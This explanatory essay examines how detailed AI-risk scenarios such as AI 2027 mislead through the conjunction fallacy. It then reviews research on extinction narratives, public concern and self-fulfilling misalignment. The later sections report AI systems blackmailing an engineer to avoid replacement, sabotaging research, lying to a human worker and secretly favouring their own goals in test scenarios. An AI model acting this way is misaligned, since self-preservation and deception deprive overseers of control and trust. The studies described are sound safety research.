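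People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be likelier than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85 percent of the students chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They seem to have judged by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and doesn't sound like a bank teller, so the added detail makes the second answer match her description better.

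Knowing the subject did not help much. When doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91 percent put an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

### Forecasts with a cause attached

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tried the same thing with forecasts for the following year. They questioned 245 students in Canada and 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability of an outcome, and others the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause.

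| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two powers suspend relations: 0.47% |
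| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30 percent: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30 percent: 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages. The professionals thought a diplomatic crisis after an invasion was more than three times as likely as a diplomatic crisis from any cause.

Each person saw only one version of a question, so the contradiction is between the two groups, not within any one person's answers. Someone who had forgotten about earthquakes could sensibly raise their estimate of a flood after a reminder, and the new estimate might be closer to the truth. A detailed story can therefore raise someone's estimate of an outcome without making it too high. The mistake is to apply the higher estimate to the story itself rather than to the outcome. Readers of essays about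 AI can easily make this mistake because they usually see the detailed version without the bare claim beside it.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another of the experiments, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood. They ranked "killed one of his employees" higher when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that such additions work best when they explain the event well, seem fairly likely on their own and had not already occurred to the reader. Instrumental convergence, as a reason for an AI to resist being switched off, meets at least the first and third conditions for most newcomers, so it might persuade them whether or not it is correct.

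### Does imagining an event make it seem likelier?

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It is often a good guide, because common things are easy to remember. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reported experiments with 877 people in which ease of recall generally matched real frequency, but other influences on memory caused systematic errors. In a later test by Tversky and Kahneman, students estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing". Other students estimated that there would be about five seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, even though that group includes all the "ing" words.

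Imagining an event can also make it easier to bring to mind. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the victory, but this made no further difference, which suggests that the image mattered more than the reasons. In a second experiment, students who imagined a college football team having a good season were more likely to predict that it would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record.

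Repetition may strengthen the effect, at least for events that stir some emotion. In *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), 30 students imagined meetings with people they knew, some pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral. On the day of the test they imagined each meeting either once or four times, then rated its plausibility from 1 to 5. The average rating for unpleasant meetings was 2.27 when imagined once and 2.77 when imagined four times. For neutral meetings it was 2.66 and 2.79, a difference that could easily be chance.

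British newspapers that keep printing the T-800 may have a similar effect on their readers, but this is a guess. The students were imagining their own lives, and a killer robot is much further from anything a reader has experienced. The students also rated plausibility, and a person can find an event plausible without thinking it probable.

### Have the results held up?

The Linda result has mostly held up. Critics argued that participants had misunderstood words such as "and" or "probability", so Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people to say how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. On average, they said about 10 would be bank tellers and 19 would be both bank tellers and feminists. Clearer wording of "and" made no difference. But the effect disappeared for a second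 character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. People expected about 18 of 100 people like him to be Republicans and about 15 to be Republican artists, so an added detail doesn't always make a description more convincing, even when it suits the character.

Charness, Karni and Levin found in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* that small payments reduced the fallacy, and that discussion in pairs, and especially in groups of three, reduced it a great deal. They doubt that it matters much in real economic decisions. But their participants saw both statements, while someone reading a long scenario has to think of the bare claim on their own.

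Asking for a number of people instead of a percentage also reduces the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 percent gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 25 percent when the question was how many men out of 100 were in each group. *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) found that adults still commit the fallacy, and that thinking aloud reduced it in judgements about people but not in a game with poker chips.

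None of these newer studies repeated the 1982 forecasting experiments, so the result most relevant to AI has weaker support than the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their questions to produce errors, so the high percentages show that the fallacy exists, but not how often people commit it in ordinary life.

### Ten steps at 80 percent

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Each step seems likely, but the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If each step had a 90 percent chance, the whole story would have about a 35 percent chance. Each step would need about a 93 percent chance to make the whole story as likely as not.

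The probability given to each step should assume that all the earlier ones have happened. In an economic collapse, for instance, a government that has already lost much of its tax revenue is more likely to cut benefits. A critic who multiplies the probabilities that the steps seem to have today can get a figure that is far too low. The method is also open to abuse, since anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into 30 steps and giving each one a probability of 80 percent out of habit.

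If ten independent stories, each with ten steps that are 80 percent likely, all end in the same catastrophe, the chance that at least one comes true is about 68 percent. Someone who dismissed the stories one at a time as improbable would badly underestimate the chance of the catastrophe.

That figure depends heavily on the stories being independent. If all ten share their first five steps, the chance of the catastrophe falls to about 32 percent, because one failure among the shared steps prevents all of them. The same reasoning applies to the Existential Risk Observatory's objection that RAND had examined only three routes to extinction. If every route requires the four abilities that RAND thought an AI would need, discovering more routes raises the risk much less than it would otherwise.

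Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios lead people to overrate the chance that a plan will succeed through a series of likely steps, and to underrate the chance that it will fail in one of many unlikely ways. Listing all the ways doesn't necessarily help. In some experiments, people judged an outcome less likely once they learned the probability of each path to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed those experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect.

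### Fiction as evidence

In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Some defend the habit by saying that nobody claims the films are true, but that a science fiction writer has already tried to picture the future and it would be wasteful to ignore the work.

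Generalization from fictional evidence means drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented and selected to write fiction. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a 2003 talk by Yudkowsky. *Seq Rerun The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing*, a forum summary of his essay on the subject, compares this to using bad data, because fiction is an unrepresentative sample of what it describes. A hundred films about robot uprisings are no better evidence than one, because film-makers need conflict and characters with bodies.

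This is right, but it does not rule out every mention of a film. Someone who has an argument that AI might resist being switched off can use HAL 9000 to illustrate it without treating *2001* as evidence. The fallacy is more likely when someone has no such argument and only finds the story familiar, or rejects the argument because it sounds like a film.

Experts who write scenarios invent events, as screenwriters do. Whether a scenario deserves more trust than a film depends on how its writers chose the events and whether anyone can check them.

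### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story about the next few years of AI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up the company's research while it races against a Chinese rival, DeepCent. During 2027 the systems go from automating all of OpenBrain's programming to superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the AI kills almost everyone and one in which the company slows down and people keep control.

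Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like. They based it on current trends, wargames, expert comments, and their own experience of OpenAI and forecasting. Eli Lifland, one of them, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with that much detail. He said vague statements are more likely to be true, but a specific hypothesis can be worth writing down even if it is unlikely.

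When the group started writing, the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought was as likely to be too early as too late. But *AI 2027* makes dozens of claims, and the chance that all of them come true is tiny, even if no other story of the same length is likelier.

Scott Alexander, another of the writers, recommended the project partly on Kokotajlo's record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he describes a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI and got most of it right. Kokotajlo's errors included expecting US restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024, when they came in 2022, and a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The record is impressive, but many people made predictions in 2021, and readers mostly hear about the ones that worked.

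### The mathematics behind the dates

The harshest criticism concerned the models the group used to justify its dates. One of them extends METR's measurements of the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In this model, the group gave considerable weight to the possibility that the horizon grows superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

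In an invented example, a horizon that doubles every six months takes five years to double ten times. If the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, the first ten doublings take 39 months, the next ten take only 14 more, and the horizon becomes infinite after five years. An AI that starts with a horizon a thousand times shorter needs about five extra years to reach the same point with steady doubling, but only 14 extra months with the accelerating curve. The accelerating forecast therefore depends much less on what AI can do now and much more on the choice of curve.

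titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked this choice and many others. The writer, a computational physicist with limited knowledge of AI, noted that the whole model was only about 300 lines of code, and praised the group for answering questions helpfully. Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared. He also released an improved model in June 2025, though titotal thought that most of the objections still applied.

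Other readers agreed with much of this but drew different conclusions. *The practical value of flawed models* calls the critique phenomenal, and its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, but the essay still defends using imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal demands too close a match with past data. Publishing a model at least lets outsiders find its mistakes, as titotal did. But a bad model can be worse than none if its precision gives people confidence they would not otherwise have. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly and wrongly forecast that Soviet output would overtake American output.

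The critique casts more doubt on the scenario's dates than on its events. If the model is wrong, superintelligence might arrive in 2035 or much later, but the question of who controls it would remain.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the predictions it could measure was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the others were on schedule.

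| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its closest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group got 65 percent by averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent, and taking their median gives 84 percent, but seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which the group considers less informative. The result for time horizons depends on what they are compared with. They had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model in which AI develops as fast as in the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on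 the group's published graph, which contained an error.

At 65 percent of the story's pace, the advance from automated programming to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

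The score would probably be higher now. In a later discussion, the group said that revenue had moved further ahead of the story and that company valuations had roughly caught up with it. *AI 2027* has the leading company reach an annualised revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) puts Anthropic past the revenue figure, citing a single source. The valuation is still far off. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment in September at a value of about $1.4 trillion.

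A more important check, the length of the tasks AI can complete, is becoming harder to measure. In a typical run of the model at the story's pace, AI can complete tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026. But according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

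The group graded its own predictions, and some of the grades are generous. It counts a passage about how developers train AI as correct, though it admits the passage was already true at publication. It also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The group calls this a potential counterexample but leaves it undecided, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users encouraged.

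The early predictions are also the least disputed part of the story. If each step of a ten-step story has an 80 percent chance of coming true, the whole story has an 11 percent chance. That rises to 21 percent once three steps have come true, or to less if those three were the likeliest. Nothing that happened in 2025 could show whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

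### When is the detail worth having?

Tversky and Kahneman argue that a narrow forecast, such as inflation between 6 and 9 percent, may be more valuable than a broad one, such as inflation between 3 and 12 percent, even though the narrow one is more likely to be wrong. Scenarios can also stretch the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but Tversky and Kahneman objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

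Writing out each step can also expose contradictions that a summary would hide. Because the Citrini essay gave figures, readers can see that the story doesn't account for half of a company's savings on wages. Specific estimates can also be corrected, unlike a general claim that AI will transform research. *AI 2027* estimated how quickly AI would speed up research, and the group has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

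For this to work, the claims need dates and measurements, and the writers should say beforehand which results would count against them. Ideally, someone else would do the grading. *My AI Predictions for 2027* is a sceptic's rival list, published because being right would not count otherwise. One prediction is that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. Another is that "nothing particularly scary happens" beyond the hype of 2025, but people could argue for years about whether the attack on Hugging Face disproves it.

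Readers also need a probability for the outcome that is separate from the story, and preferably more than one story, so that they don't mistake one route for all of them. Adding stories doesn't fully solve the problem, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who worked through many scenarios could end up with probabilities adding up to more than 100 percent. *AI 2027* came with forecasts and models, and Alexander's introduction had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but most people who hear of it will probably remember the year in the title.

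## What do worst-case stories do to public concern, policy and AI systems?

People who study the present harms of AI, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, often complain that talk of existential risk draws attention away from those harms. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. In 2016, before ChatGPT, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that misguided fears about AI could divert resources from more useful work.

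Less attention to bias could mean that people worry less about it after reading about extinction, that journalists write fewer articles about it, or that governments and foundations spend less on it. We can learn little about one of these effects from evidence about another. In the news that Allaham and colleagues sorted, economic risks came up far more often than existential ones. Extinction had clearly not pushed the other subjects out of the news by 2024, though nobody knows how much more coverage they would have had without it.

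### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of how worst-case stories affect the public. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

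Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about AI's immediate risks, the third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

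Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study, in February 2024, asked 3,000 Americans what AI would cause or be capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its impact. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about the two separately, and in June they put all three questions to another 4,800 Americans. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines.

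| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

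Significance here takes into account that the researchers tested many hypotheses at once, since some of them would look true by chance.

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about anything else. In the first study, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, whereas distraction would have made them think it less capable. In every group of the third study, participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

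The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, where participants who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The result just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the third study. The published figures for the third study imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among those participants. But the third study recruited only Americans, while half of the participants in the second were British, so it could not have detected an effect confined to Britain.

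Participants in the third study also rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, even though the end of humanity would be far worse than a biased hiring program. Some may not have taken the existential outcomes literally, or a scale that stops at 10 may have left them no room to show the difference.

Reading five headlines is limited exposure, so the experiments cannot show what happens to someone who reads such headlines for years. The control group had also already lived through the extinction warnings of 2023. Nor did the ratings force participants to choose between risks. A participant could give every risk a 9, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on research into loss of control cannot spend the same million on research into bias. Hoes and Gilardi did not study budgets or legislation, where the people who complain of distraction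 have most to lose. Someone could test whether the warnings diverted money or attention from other risks by comparing particular funders' spending, or the time parliamentary committees gave to each subject, before and after 2023.

### Do the warnings move people to act?

A warning may achieve very little even if it leaves other worries intact. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement for AI regulation. Google searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose as news outlets reported on a teenager's suicide and his use of a chatbot.

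They suggest three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, which makes a story like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. And they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, which is hard with a takeover by a superintelligence. All three tendencies are familiar from other research, but Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

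They did test messages in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. With this method, called maximum difference scaling, respondents couldn't give every risk a high rating.

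Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

The ranking can help a campaigner choose a theme, but it shows less than the paper claims. The method measures only which messages people prefer, so one theme would have come first even if none of the 18 would have moved anybody to act. Nobody signed a petition or contacted a representative. The focus groups also cast doubt on the winning theme, because people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

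Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The score for mental health fell sharply because of a single message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The score for existential risk may depend just as much on how its messages were worded. The paper's summary says that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in its results the theme ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

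The writers had an interest in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which does research to find members of the public who might act on AI risks. Their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a June survey, so the October test confirmed a strategy the organisations favoured. But Trippenbach and colleagues take the extinction risk seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they were not looking for a way to dismiss that risk.

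Their plan nearly reverses the distraction hypothesis. They hope campaigns about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would later help prevent catastrophes too. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change", but a message test can't show that. The paper is more careful, and warns that such campaigns could stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing about a system that nobody can switch off.

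*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a famous counterexample, because it did raise public concern about a danger on that scale. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the danger was not abstract to its audience, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many of whom had lived through the Second World War. They may be right, which would mean that the trouble with extinction messages is that the danger seems remote, not that the subject is extinction. In that case, a few years of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could change the result.

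### What people fear, and what they expect

Surveys generally find that many people are worried about AI when asked. In the British survey that Cave and colleagues published in 2019, respondents said how they felt about each fear and, separately, whether it was likely to come true.

| Fear | Closest archetype | Concerned | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Economic collapse | 51% | 35% |
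| Alienation | None | 51% | 18% |
| Uprising | The Terminator | 45% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | The Borg | 38% | 12% |

Alienation worried as many respondents as obsolescence did, and more than the uprising did, although far fewer had heard of it. A scenario evidently doesn't need a famous film to worry people. The table also shows that most people who disliked the idea of alienation did not expect it to happen, so a poll that measures only concern may reveal little about what people expect.

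More recent figures look similar. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and found that 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that various polls put concern about loss of control at around 60 percent, and that this concern has held steady. They also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 percent of Americans worried that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. These surveys asked different questions in different countries, so we can't tell from them whether fear has grown since 2019.

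The figure for loss of control fits poorly with the view that people shut out the thought of catastrophe. If about as many people worry about losing control of AI as about losing jobs to it, many are worrying without acting. This is partly because they give other problems higher priority. When Seismic asked people to rank problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People may also feel helpless. In the British survey, 62 percent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. "Who is going to ask me?" one respondent wrote. Someone who feels that way could find the danger of extinction believable and still see no point in signing a petition.

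### Do the warnings encourage violence?

A few people have gone much further than petitions. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, writes that the suspect left a manifesto listing AI executives to kill and had earlier told the makers of a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race".

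Abrams argues that apocalyptic language about AI may be making such attacks more common. People who think the end is near will tolerate more risk and may feel that the usual moral rules no longer apply. Abrams sees the same pattern in the Islamic State and among white supremacists who want to hasten the collapse of society. The article's other AI-related case is the Zizians, a small, cult-like group linked to six deaths. Their leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it.

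The order of events in the Altman case fits this argument. Before the attack, the suspect said he believed that AI would probably end humanity, and it is reasonable to think that this belief was part of his motive. But Abrams's claim is about rhetoric, and rhetoric caused the attack only if the suspect would have been less likely to attack had public figures spoken about AI more calmly. He might have reached the same belief through a calm argument, or been drawn to violence first and then found a cause to suit it. Ted Kaczynski, whom Abrams also discusses, sent bombs for nearly 20 years to bring down industrial society, long before executives began to warn about extinction from AI.

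One of the article's own figures suggests that belief in a coming apocalypse is a poor predictor of violence. In a 2022 poll, nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. The rhetoric could still be dangerous, because a message that reaches hundreds of millions of people can do serious harm even if it moves only a handful of them to violence. But because so few believers turn violent, two cases cannot settle whether the rhetoric causes attacks. Better evidence might come from experiments that measure support for violence after people read differently worded warnings, or from a count of attacks over time that adjusts for the amount of coverage and the number of people angry about AI for other reasons, such as losing their jobs.

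Abrams's advice is also hard to apply. Abrams wants leaders to be open about risks but to rely on "facts and not fear". The article's examples of apocalyptic rhetoric include Peter Thiel's lectures about the Antichrist, which are unnecessary for discussing AI safety, but also Altman's statement to senators that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", which is about as mild as a warning can be. A researcher who believes the chance of extinction is above 10 percent can avoid talk of demons and say plainly that violence is wrong, but can't make that estimate comforting by wording it carefully.

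### Could stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

The stories may also affect how AI systems behave. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it (pretraining), and its developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). The collection includes film plots, news about killer robots and essays on AI risk. If most of its text about AI describes machines that deceive people and refuse to be switched off, the model may learn to predict that an AI assistant would do the same, and act that way when it takes on the role. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

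In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models from scratch. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed the text about AI that a list of blocked terms could catch, along with unflattering mentions of other intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. Two more versions were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One version's documents described AIs that misbehave, and the other's described AIs that face the same temptations and behave well. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries.

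The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action always served one of the aims that instrumental convergence predicts, such as avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, taken from a passage in *AI 2027*, a model designing its successor had to choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in most of the scenarios, but the researchers held back 1,503 scenarios to test whether the effect would spread to new situations.

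| What the model had read | Misaligned choices, questions covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a far larger effect than documents about misbehaving ones. Those about misbehaving AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points, to 51 percent, on the questions they covered and made no difference on the others. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so random answers could explain the 51 percent. They could not explain the drop to 9 percent after the documents about well-behaved AIs, or to 6 percent on questions those documents did not cover.

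Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same extra training, called post-training, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. After this, the model trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 34 percent of the time, and the one trained with good examples did so 9 percent of the time. The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained without it, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need examples of bad behaviour before later training can target it. However, when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

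The fall from 45 to 31 percent is the best evidence that existing writing about AI does damage, but it doesn't show whether *The Terminator*, technical papers on deceptive AI or product announcements were responsible. The filter caught more than 9 percent of the pretraining documents, including ordinary discussion of AI as well as writing about hostile machines.

The experiment has other limits, which Tice and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The models are tiny by current standards, and they answered multiple-choice questions, which is much easier than carrying out a plan. Training each version took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers did not have the computing power to repeat it and see how much the results vary by chance. Their post-training also left out several methods that leading companies now use.

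If the results hold for larger models, they give writers little reason to avoid the subject of AI risk. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than removing all the text about AI, and doing both gave no clear extra benefit over adding examples alone. Many of the examples also describe the danger, since the AI in them considers the misaligned action before rejecting it. It would be much easier for a handful of companies to add such documents to their training data than for everyone else to stop writing about AI risk.

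### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

The best-known case of an AI that seems to behave like a film character comes from a test by Anthropic. The company gave its model Claude Opus 4 a fictional scenario in which another system was about to replace it and the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the scenario left the model only two real options, to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

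Retellings of such tests often leave out how the test was set up. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter discusses a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television and in the *New York Times*, in which GPT-4 lied to a human worker to get past a website's check for robots. Gefter calls the popular version "wildly misleading". If the hypothesis about training data is right, such retellings could also affect the next generation of models, which will be trained on them.

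In May 2026 Anthropic posted on X that it traced the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). In the company's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are slightly more cautious. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it expected an AI to do in one, and that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

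The researchers offer two main pieces of evidence. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model predicts worse behavior from AIs in general than from Claude, whose character Anthropic has trained. They also trained a model on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them about blackmail, and it misbehaved less. In one experiment, such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

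This shows that good stories help, but not that bad stories caused the problem, since a remedy can work without removing the cause. Training without stories about good robots also worked. When the researchers trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent. A direct test would be to remove depictions of hostile AIs from Claude's pretraining data, train the model again and see whether it still resorts to blackmail. Neither of the company's accounts describes such a test.

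Anthropic has better grounds for the broader claim that the behaviour came from pretraining and that later training failed to correct it. The company had considered whether its post-training was accidentally rewarding such behaviour, but found that it slightly reduced the problem. Nearly all of its safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chat, while in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with access to tools. Anthropic is therefore admitting that its own safety training was inadequate, though it has an obvious interest in blaming the internet for its product's faults. Its *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version, says that Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. It adds that the company's checks still cannot rule out catastrophic actions in other situations.

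### Stories without any AI in them

Pretraining data contains far more fiction about people than about machines, and people in thrillers often blackmail each other. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether such stories can change an AI assistant. The researchers gave the model GPT-4.1 additional training on 6,000 short stories in which every character is human. In 100 of them, a helpful character gives good advice until somebody insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The researchers then had another AI play a user who becomes rude mid-conversation. The model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of these conversations, compared with 0.9 percent for a model trained only on harmless stories. It gave no harmful advice when the user stayed polite.

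A model also picks up more from some characters than others. In another experiment, half of the stories had a helpful character with an odd habit, such as bringing up bees when told not to do something, and the other half had a dismissive character who brought up crows. The researchers swapped the two habits in case one was easier to learn. The model showed the helpful character's habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 percent.

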